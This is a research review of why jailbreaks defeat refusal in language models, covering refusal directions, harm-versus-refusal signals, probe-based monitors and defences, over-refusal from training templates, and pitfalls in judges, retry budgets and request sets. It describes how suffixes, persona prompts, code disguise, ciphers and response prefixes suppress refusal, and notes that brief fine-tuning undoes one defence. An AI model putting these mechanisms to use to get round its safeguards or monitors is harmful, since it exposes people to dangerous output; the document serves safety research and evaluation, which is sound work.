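A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called its internal activations, and updates that list at every layer before predicting the next token. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers and uses 3,584 numbers per token. Each list is a point in a 3,584-dimensional space, and the difference between two lists is a direction in that space. Researchers look for directions that correspond to a recognisable property, such as the sentiment of a text, and measure how far a prompt's activations lie along them. They can also alter the activations along a direction while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes.

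### A direction tied to refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the template markers after the instruction. The direction is the difference between the two averages, the measure that Ball and colleagues later applied to suffixes:

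r = (1/|H|) Σ a(x) over x in H − (1/|B|) Σ a(x) over x in B

Here H is the set of harmful instructions, B is the set of harmless ones, and a(x) is the activation for instruction x at a given layer and marker. Each combination of layer and marker gives one candidate for r. For each model, the researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

The subtraction shows only that activations along r differ between harmful and harmless instructions, so they tested r's effect on refusal in two ways. When they erased r from the activations, models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. When they added r, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Erasing r barely changed most scores on general knowledge and maths, so it had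 not simply broken the models.

With r erased, the Llama 2 models kept much of their resistance to harmful requests when they had their default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without that prompt and 22.6% with it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. This suggests that something besides r can support refusal in these models.

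Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof, and r is probably not the only direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models.

Arditi and colleagues also examined one suffix found by automated search, on the smallest Qwen model. This suffix reduced activity along r to about the level of a harmless request, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The suffix found by search also drew attention away from the harmful instruction, which fits the later attention account of suffixes. These results come from one suffix on one small model, so they are weak evidence about other formats.

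### Seven attacks compared

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of jailbreak on five models, focusing on attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention in each layer. In each model, the researchers found the head that most strongly promoted a refusal word, such as "Sorry", on harmful prompts, and the head that most strongly promoted an agreeable word, such as "Sure", on harmless ones. They then measured both heads on jailbreak prompts. In the table, a value of 1 means the usual level on harmful requests for the refusal head, and the usual level on harmless requests for the agreement head.

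| Prompt | Llama 2 7B, agreement | Llama 2 7B, refusal | Vicuna 7B, agreement | Vicuna 7B, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Searched suffix (GCG) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Layered fiction (DeepInception) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
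| Rewriting inside another task (ReNeLLM) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Code completion (CodeChameleon) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Mutated templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

He et al. conclude that every attack weakened the refusal signal and strengthened the agreement signal, in different proportions. Their results fully support only the claim about the agreement signal. It was higher than on plain harmful requests in all 35 combinations of attack and model, though sometimes only slightly. The refusal signal stayed within 2% of its usual level in eight of the 35. On Llama 2 7B, the searched suffix and PAIR raised the agreement signal almost to its normal level for a harmless request and left the refusal signal unchanged.

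AutoDAN barely changed the agreement signal on the same model. He et al. tracked the model's whole answer to one AutoDAN prompt. The model began by refusing, but the refusal signal then faded and the model went on to help. Measurements taken immediately before the first word can miss this kind of failure.

The study measured these heads but did not alter them, so it shows what accompanies a successful jailbreak rather than what causes it. What the signals mean also depends on the words chosen. For Vicuna 7B, the "agreement" word was "Title", which may reflect the layout of an answer more than willingness to help. All five models are Llama models or were trained from them, and none has more than 13 billion parameters.

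### One mechanism or several

If all formats weaken refusal through the same internal change, a defence that blocks that change should stop them all. A defence built against known attacks may miss new ones if the formats work in different ways. The refusal direction makes a shared change plausible, and earlier work cited by He and colleagues found that different jailbreaks shifted activations in similar ways.

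Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's activations at the last token of a prompt whether the attack would succeed. On new prompts made with the same methods, the probes were right at least 80% of the time for three models and 70% for the other two.

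The researchers then trained new probes on nine of the ten most successful methods at a time and tested them on the tenth. Accuracy on the tenth method usually averaged below 70% and was often worse than guessing. The probes transferred better on a Mistral model that had no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

The probes could also have failed because some methods worked far more often than others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median success rate was 4% and the highest was 40%. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well just by detecting which method was used. It would then fail on an unfamiliar method, even if that method worked in the same way as the familiar ones.

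Kirch and colleagues answer part of this objection with their interventions. As predicted, the models complied with plain harmful requests more often when they shifted activations towards what a probe associated with success, and less often when they shifted them towards what it associated with failure. The probes had evidently found features that affect compliance. This does not show that each attack relies on different features, and Kirch and colleagues accept that there may be a universal feature their probes could not detect.

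### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Better evidence for several mechanisms comes from work that separates two things the refusal direction might represent, the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it. A model could fail to detect that a request is harmful, or it could detect the harm and answer anyway.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models encode harmfulness and refusal at different positions in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, while at the last marker of the chat template they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The activations for a harmful request that the model accepted therefore resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position and those for accepted harmless requests at the second. On Llama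 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical, according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides.

To show that the directions have different effects, the researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction seems to change the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mainly produces words of refusal.

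A reader of the team's blog post, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name and that the direction may only elicit refusal words, without any higher-level decision to decline. The experiment still separates the harmfulness and refusal directions, but it leaves uncertain what the refusal direction represents.

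In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same distinction to compare three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, and saw similar patterns on Qwen2.5-7B. They measured both signals before the answer and over its first 32 tokens.

| Attack | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (DAN) | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | Weak | Strong | Strong |
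| Request disguised as code (CodeAttack) | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

The three attacks thus avoided refusal in three different ways. In the first two, the model's activations showed a harm signal once it was writing the harmful answer, but it did not stop. The PAIR result fits poorly with Chua and colleagues' summary, in which successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the answer, but it agrees with He and colleagues' finding that PAIR left Llama 2 7B's refusal signal intact. A refusal signal at the end of the prompt is apparently not enough to make a model refuse.

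These are measurements, not interventions. Chowdhury and colleagues intervened in their role-play experiments. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same form, and calculated how much of the usual difference between them survived inside the role-play:

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ ÷ ‖r‖²

In this formula, r is the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests asked plainly, and δ is the same difference with the role-play added. A score near 1 means the difference kept its strength, and a score near 0 means little of it remained. When role-play overcame refusal, the difference stayed strong at the request but weakened at the markers that open the assistant's turn. It weakened less when the model still refused.

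Chowdhury and colleagues then reversed some of the changes at those markers without changing the prompt, and refusal returned. They chose their settings on one group of requests and tested them on others, which makes this some of the strongest causal evidence for any format.

Response prefixes need a different explanation because they come after those markers. A model's activations for earlier tokens cannot depend on later ones, so supplying the start of the answer doesn't change anything computed from the prompt. Kwon (2026) found in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that a short agreeable opening cut refusal on Qwen2.5-1.5B from 100% to 3%. A harm probe scored the requests the model now answered as high as those it had refused.

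Kwon's attempts to restore refusal show why such experiments need controls. Overwriting the activations at the start of the answer with those from harmful prompts restored refusal completely, but so did overwriting them with activations from harmless prompts. Apparently any large disruption had that effect. Adding only the harm direction, a narrower change, restored refusal on 48% of requests, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same strength. In a further test, adding it over the first half of the response worked as well as adding it throughout, and the second half contributed almost nothing.

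Kwon also blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the supplied opening in a base model. The share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The opening therefore strongly influenced the answer even without a safety mechanism to defeat. Kwon concludes that response prefixes work mainly because models ordinarily tend to continue a text. This supports the idea that safety training is shallow, though most of the interventions used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

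These results suggest that the formats weaken refusal through several mechanisms rather than one. Refusal could still have a single main control, because formats can interfere with it at different points. A coded request may never register as harmful. Role-play weakens the effect of recognised harm just before the answer, and a response prefix makes the model continue from after that point, with the answer already begun.

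### What the refusal signal stands for

Models also decline questions they cannot answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (September 2026), Son, Kim and colleagues asked whether "I don't know" and "I can't help with that" have the same internal basis. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question had no knowable answer, such as a request for an invented person's phone number, another asked for something unsafe or private, and the other two were answerable versions of these.

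The researchers tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each with and without extra training in both kinds of refusal. For each kind, they calculated a direction by subtracting activations on the answerable questions from activations on the refused ones. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, they largely overlapped, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79.

The overlap was uneven. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals identified "I don't know" refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on "I don't know" refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above chance. Son and colleagues describe a process in which the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds in later layers. The final layers did separate words about uncertainty from words about law and privacy, but the accuracy gap between the probes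 was already present in early layers, so the two stages may not be so distinct.

If this is right, a refusal direction calculated from harmful and harmless requests is only partly about safety. Weakening it to reduce over-refusal might also make a model less likely to admit ignorance. Son and colleagues did not test that. They also kept only questions on which all six models behaved as intended, so the result may not hold for borderline requests.

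The other September study, *Refuse without Refusal*, traced some of what models learn about refusal to the wording of their training replies. Its experimenters trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the replies to the harmful ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training reply to a harmful request | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful AdvBench requests answered |
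|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% |
| Refusal in one of 15 wordings, then explanation | 55% | 2% |
| Refusal statement only | 48% | 3% |
| Fixed thank-you, then explanation | 44% | 2% |
| Standard refusal statement, then explanation | 39% | 2% |

A fixed opening caused many false refusals even when it was only a polite thank-you, so the repetition mattered as well as the meaning. Varying the refusal's wording reduced false refusals, as did moving the refusal to the end of the reply. With the refusal at the end, the model answered 60% of the harmless prompts. The experimenters also checked which words in 79 harmless prompts most influenced the start of the answer. With the standard replies, isolated risky-sounding words had the most influence in 48 of the prompts, but this never happened with explanations alone.

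In another experiment, training examples included the refusal statement only when the request contained a chosen word, such as "steal" or "shoot". Models then answered fewer harmless questions containing that word. For "shoot", the share answered fell from 88% to 72%. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% after training with a different chosen word, so little of that drop was specific to "money". With 50 questions per word, some of the smaller effects could be chance.

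Because only the training replies changed, this is good causal evidence that a template can tie refusal to superficial cues. The template did not make Llama safer against attacks either. Across four jailbreak-style benchmarks, the model gave harmful answers 21% of the time after training on the standard replies and 20% after training on explanations alone. Training on explanations alone did slightly worse on MaliciousInstruct, another set of direct requests, where compliance rose from 2% to 6%.

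### Uses in monitoring and defence

Harm recognition is separate from refusal and sometimes survives when refusal fails, which suggests that a monitor should read the model's internal harm signal. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, called Latent Guard, from a model's own activations. It was 75% accurate on persuasive jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It still worked after the researchers trained models to accept harmful requests.

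Response prefixes cannot alter what a prompt-only monitor reads, but the same is true of an ordinary input filter. Kwon's probe flagged every harmful request in its main test set and no ordinary ones, which is no better than its accuracy on plain requests. It also flagged 12% of XSTest's safe prompts, and that rate rose to 64% when Kwon added more varied harmful requests to its training data. CodeAttack's weak harm signal suggests that attacks that hide the harm in the prompt would probably defeat the probe too.

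Chua and colleagues' defence, HARC, trains a model so that the harm and refusal signals rise together before and during its answer. It lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama. Ordinary safety training on the same data reduced attack success on Llama to 15.7% but raised refusals of the harmless prompts to 23.9%. The comparison does not show how much of HARC's advantage comes from linking the two signals, because HARC also penalises the model for drifting from its original answers to harmless requests.

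HARC was much less effective against CodeAttack, whose success rate on Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Chua and colleagues attribute this to CodeAttack's weak harm signal, which gives the training little to strengthen. HARC worked better on Llama 3.1 70B, where CodeAttack fell from 68.8% to 24.2% and three other attacks fell to below 1%. They did not test HARC against attackers who knew about it. Training on about 160 harmful examples undid the defence, so it offers little protection once a model's weights are public.

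Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, because outside researchers cannot read the activations of closed ones. Almost all of it also comes from single prompts. Son and colleagues leave conversations to future work, and none of these experiments tracked the harm and refusal signals across turns as an attacker adapted to a model's replies. A developer who wants to use these signals against multi-turn attacks would first have to check that the harm signal responds to harm spread over several messages.

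## How judges, budgets and request sets change the result

A model can have different attack success rates in two formats even if both weaken refusal equally. The judge may make more mistakes on one format's responses, or one format may get more attempts. Flawed requests can also hide a real difference between formats.

### Answers that only look harmful

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT partly because published success rates often did not match how harmful the answers were. One earlier study had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4, and printed the start of an apparently dangerous answer. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the full answers they got were mostly empty or incoherent.

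They then had five people rate 1,361 responses from four models to prompts altered by 17 jailbreak methods, and compared the ratings with those of automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that only searched for refusal phrases rated responses 0.48 too high on average. Its ranking of the methods on GPT-3.5 also tended to run opposite to the human ranking, with a correlation of −0.39. StrongREJECT's own judge scores usefulness as well as willingness:

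score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

The judge scores refusal as either 0 or 1, and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is on scales from 0 to 1. An answer that agrees to help but is neither specific nor convincing scores zero, like a refusal. This judge's average bias was 0.01 and its ranking correlation was 0.85. HarmBench's classifier did about as well, so automated judging was not itself the problem.

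The choice of judge can even reverse a format's apparent effect. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attacks in three ways. These are averages over three small open models, with 50 requests each:

| What the model received | No refusal phrase found | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge using StrongREJECT's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Twenty examples of compliance, then the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
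| Searched suffix (GCG) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Layered fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Translation into less widely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |

Translation raised success by 83 points over a plain request when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, but lowered it by 5 points when the Qwen3 judge scored the responses. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses chosen for review only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but gave no help. No judge was always the strictest. The classifier scored layered fiction at zero but translation at 62.7%. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for these responses, so the table shows how much the judges' results differed but not which judge was right.

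A judge's accuracy depends partly on the model that runs it, so copying a respected judge's instructions does not guarantee the same accuracy. *JailMeter* (2026) tested several judging methods with increasingly capable models. Most methods became more accurate, but StrongREJECT's precision and recall fell to zero with GPT-5.1, meaning it correctly identified no successful attacks. The paper attributes this to StrongREJECT's strict criteria, which a stronger model applies even more strictly. Evaluators who change a judge's model therefore need to validate the judge again.

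### Formats that make the model less able

Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks can make a model worse at the task. To separate ability from willingness, they applied 37 jailbreak methods in two settings where refusal should play no part. In one, they sent harmful requests to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. In the other, they gave GPT-4o harmless multiple-choice questions. The methods best at preventing refusal in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers in both settings.

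Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics or biology questions, then used jailbreaks to get answers and checked them. The "tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that it loses:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when the jailbreak gets an answer) ÷ original accuracy

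If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right but only 60% of those it answers under a jailbreak, it has lost a third of its accuracy, so the tax is one-third. The highest tax was 92%, on mathematics, when another model rewrote the prompt. Prompts with many examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly. Telling the model to ignore the ban did not reduce it, so the refusal training had not caused the losses. Methods with similar success rates often had very different taxes, so a success rate alone does not show how useful the answers were.

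Stronger models now lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models with five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Accuracy fell more on questions that required reasoning than on those that mainly required recall, and longer jailbreak prompts tended to reduce it more.

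Nikolić and colleagues found no such benefit from size when they compared Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The results may differ because the studies used different attacks. The methods that degraded answers most in their study rewrote the prompt, which could lose information that no model can recover. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the Claude study were ciphers, which preserve the question for any model that can decode them. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. A cipher that produced useless answers from an older model may therefore produce useful ones from a newer model, even if neither refuses.

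### Judges that make different mistakes on different formats

Let α be the true share of harmful responses. If a judge catches a share T of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share F of the harmless ones, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected attack success rate is:

expected ASR = T × α + F × (1 − α)

Suppose two formats each produce harmful answers half the time. For one format, the judge catches 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so it labels 60% of all responses harmful. For the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so it labels 46% harmful. The judge is right 80% of the time on both formats, yet its errors create a false 14-point difference. A single accuracy figure cannot rule out such a difference, so evaluators need the judge's error rates for each format.

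*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judge errors are common. Its researchers collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models to plain requests and four attacks. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Their errors varied with the attack, the model and the subject of the request.

This sample was unusually hard to judge because it contained only responses that StrongREJECT's smaller, fine-tuned judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge should recognise. Human labellers rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Their harmful count included instructions that would not work, as long as the model was trying to comply, so a stricter standard would have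 given a lower figure.

The same judge had shown almost no bias in Souly and colleagues' test. Both results are possible if harmful responses are rare among those the judge reads. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 responses, of which 50 are harmful, and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Even if it flags all 50, it also flags 199 harmless responses, so only about a fifth of its flags are correct.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. A reported rate of 80% with a precision of 50% becomes 40%. The correction does not count harmful responses that the judge missed, so it can make a format look safer than it is.

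### Unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer

The rule that Li and colleagues use, which counts unsafe reasoning even when the final answer is safe, can change the conclusion about whether reasoning helps. On SORRY-Bench, with none of their own attack text added, four models that can run with or without extended reasoning had these rates:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning, either text unsafe | With reasoning, final answer unsafe |
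|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.79% | 15.63% | 11.48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.03% | 21.88% | 13.30% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.47% | 15.43% | 9.25% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.92% | 12.31% | 9.12% |
| Average | 9.30% | 16.31% | 10.79% |

Under their rule, reasoning raised the average unsafe rate by 7.0 points, a relative increase of about three-quarters. The rate rose by 1.5 points when only final answers were counted, so about a third of the responses counted as unsafe with reasoning had a safe final answer.

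The small average change in final answers hides differences between models. Reasoning made the three Qwen models' answers less safe, by 2.7 to 6.3 points, but made GLM-4.5-Air's answers safer by 5.8 points. An evaluator who used only the average might conclude that reasoning hardly matters.

Which text evaluators should count depends on what users can see. Someone who runs an open model can read harmful instructions in its reasoning, even if the model then refuses. If a service hides the reasoning, the final answer is a better measure of what a user can obtain. Evaluators can report rates for the reasoning, the final answer and the two combined, so readers can choose the one that fits.

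The judge was also inconsistent. When gpt-oss-20b refused a request to explain how to spread fake news, the judge labelled the reasoning behind the refusal "safe" about 80% of the time, "controversial" 10% and "unsafe" 10%. Li and colleagues therefore took the majority of nine verdicts. If each verdict independently has a 10% chance of being "unsafe", the chance of five or more "unsafe" verdicts is less than 0.1%. They also found that an ordinary Qwen3 model labelled this example consistently and correctly when asked to give a brief reason before its verdict, but the extra text makes judging slower and more expensive.

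### How retries change the comparison

Unequal numbers of attempts can reverse a comparison between formats, as the earlier formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, shows. Suppose one format succeeds on 10% of attempts and another on 2%. If the first gets one attempt and the second gets ten, their success rates are 10% and 18%, so the first looks much weaker even though it is five times as effective per attempt.

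Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison in a 2023 study, which reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for GCG. The study's method used the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG got only one response. With a 1% chance of success per response, 392 independent responses would give a 98% chance of at least one success.

Researchers tested how often an attacker could succeed by repeating plain requests. They sampled 50 responses to each of 160 requests from Llama 2 7B at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests got at least one successful answer. In an earlier study with the same model and requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. Much of the methods' apparent success could therefore have come from repetition, though the two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap may not mean much.

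Choosing the best of several methods has the same effect. In Souly and colleagues' tests, no single jailbreak had an average score above 0.74 on any of the three models. When they took the best of the 37 methods for each request, the averages were 0.95 to 0.99.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which estimates the chance of at least one success in k attempts, assumes that every request has the same success rate p, but some requests are much harder than others. Suppose a model always answers 10% of the requests and never answers the rest. The average success rate per attempt is 10%, so the formula predicts 65% after ten attempts, but the true rate stays at 10%. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but an attacker may learn from a refusal, or the refusal may stay in the conversation and make the next one more likely. At a low temperature, repeated attempts may return nearly the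 same text.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow p to differ between requests. They run n attempts per request, estimate how widely p varies, and use this to predict the success rate after N attempts:

ASR after N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n) × (n ÷ N)^α

Here α is a number fitted to the data, not the α in the judging formula. The larger it is, the faster the remaining refusals decline as attempts increase. If α is 0.4 and half the requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, the formula predicts 80% after 1,000. In the paper's tests, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The formula treats repeated attempts at the same request as independent, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from each reply.

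Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes simple random changes to the text did worse than another attack on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar reversal on Vicuna, where repeated rewriting beat layered fiction by 64% to 32% under the original settings but lost by 16% to 66% when both had at most five responses per request. Nguyen's team had also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting method could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole change. In MT-JailBench, changing budgets and judges also changed the ranking of multi-turn methods.

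Retries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100. Nguyen and colleagues measured their 50% success rate with the Qwen3 judge, using 100 responses to each plain request. On the same test, checking for refusal phrases gave 100%, the trained classifier 80%, and a rough check by hand 42%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that attacks based on heavy sampling gain the most from false flags, and recommends counting a success only when the judge flags several responses to the same request.

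Another option is to require every attempt to succeed, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does. In ten independent attempts, an attack that works 90% of the time on a request is almost certain to succeed at least once but has only a 35% chance of succeeding every time. At-least-once success better measures the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, while success on every attempt shows whether a format reliably weakens refusal.

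### Requests that cannot show a difference

Some requests in standard sets are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly forbidden prompts. Models had complied with 31% to 52% of them when asked plainly. Some were requests for dating-app tips or an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. Of ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The original study had treated a success rate above 80% on that topic as evidence that OpenAI's ban was failing.

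Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts*, sorted unsuitable prompts into three groups. Some are benign, such as a question about treating high blood pressure. Some are not harmful enough to trigger a refusal reliably. Others allow a harmless answer, such as a question about whether a false alibi is illegal. The researchers removed or rewrote between 32.5% and 55.7% of the prompts in each of four request sets, while a fifth needed no changes. They dropped whole topics when most of the prompts seemed benign, so they may have lost some harmful ones.

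Harmless requests can hide part of a format's effect. Suppose 30% of a request set is harmless, and the judge counts those requests as successes in every format. If a format raises success on the harmful requests from 0% to 40%, the overall rate rises from 30% to 58%, a gain of 28 points instead of 40.

Requests that no model can answer also hide differences between models or formats. Souly and colleagues found one that asked for classified information about nuclear weapons and another that asked for a diagnosis without giving any symptoms. For StrongREJECT, they chose questions to which a person with internet access could give a good answer within an hour, so that a poor answer could be attributed to the model or the format.

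Published requests can also end up in training data. A model that has learned to refuse an AdvBench request may not refuse a reworded version, and an evaluator could mistake this for the effect of a new format. Judges can have the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested Qwen3Guard-8B, which is from the same family as Li and colleagues' judge. It classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The paper suggests that training on the public prompts may be one reason, but the new prompts also disguised harmful requests in professional language, which may have made them harder to classify. The test covered only prompts, so it does not measure how often the judge erred on responses in Li and colleagues' study.

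### Harmless controls

A low attack success rate can mean that a model recognises harm, that it refuses anything in an unfamiliar format, or that it cannot read the request. Harmless requests in the same format help tell these apart. If a model explains how to remove limescale when asked plainly but refuses when the question is encoded, the format is triggering the refusal. If it replies with nonsense, it probably cannot decode the question.

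XSTest provides suitable controls. Wang and colleagues used it to test how opening words affect refusal, and separately reported refusals of safe prompts, refusals of unsafe prompts and harmful responses. Most evaluations use XSTest's prompts only in their plain form, but to compare formats, an evaluator has to put the safe prompts into every format tested.

Some requests fall between safe and unsafe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* sorts prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, and scores safety separately from the helpfulness of safe answers. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and it was more helpful in all three groups.

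### What a fair comparison needs

Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend many of the same precautions. Applied to formats, they come to this:

| Part of the test | Keep the same for every format | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | The full list of harmful requests | How the evaluator chose them, and the success rate when asked plainly |
| System | Model version, system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting | Each setting, and the interface |
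| Attempts | Responses per request and the rule for stopping | Success after one attempt and after several larger numbers |
| Judge | Model, instructions, threshold and the text it reads | Its errors against human labels, separately for each format |
| Harmless controls | The full list of harmless requests | Refusals and unusable answers, separately for each format |

Even with equal numbers of responses, attacks may differ in total model calls, because some also use other models to write or revise prompts. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting those extra calls. They also advise computing the final score with a different judge from the one that guided the attack, since an attack can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes.

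Souly and colleagues calculate that with StrongREJECT's 313 requests, the margin of error on a single average score is at most about five points at 90% confidence. Detecting smaller differences between formats takes more requests or a request-by-request comparison, which removes the variation caused by some requests being harder than others.

Evaluators should also save every response, including failed attempts, with its prompt, settings and verdict. Other researchers can then apply a new judge or count fewer attempts without running the attacks again. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records were not detailed enough.

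## Why a format works on one model and fails on another

Even when the requests, attempt budget and judge stay the same, a format that defeats one model may barely affect another. The comparison of suffixes and response prefixes by Li and colleagues shows this for individual models. These are some of their results on SORRY-Bench, with extended reasoning switched on and harmful text counted in either the reasoning or the answer:

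| Model | Text as a suffix | Text as a response prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.76% | 34.95% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 1.97% | 15.20% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 5.77% | 10.48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.54% | 39.14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.07% | 36.49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.04% | 37.25% |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct | 10.36% | 43.79% |

Seed-OSS was safer than Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B when the text was a suffix, but it was the least safe model in the table when the text was a response prefix. Its rate more than quadrupled, while Qwen3-Next's nearly doubled.

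A model's training, its use of reasoning, the filters around it, and its ability to follow the format could each produce differences like these. Researchers can rarely change one of these factors alone, so most of the evidence comes from comparing models that happen to be alike in some respects.

### Training

Li and colleagues ranked their 32 open models by worst case. For each model, they took the highest attack success rate on each of the five request sets, either with their text in any position or with no added text, and averaged the five rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3 were the safest families. Mistral v0.3, ByteDance's Seed-OSS and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were the most vulnerable.

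This method is slightly unfair to models that can switch reasoning on and off. The researchers tested those models in both modes, so the worst result for each comes from about twice as many conditions. Both gpt-oss models still finished in the top three, but the extra conditions may partly explain Seed-OSS's low position.

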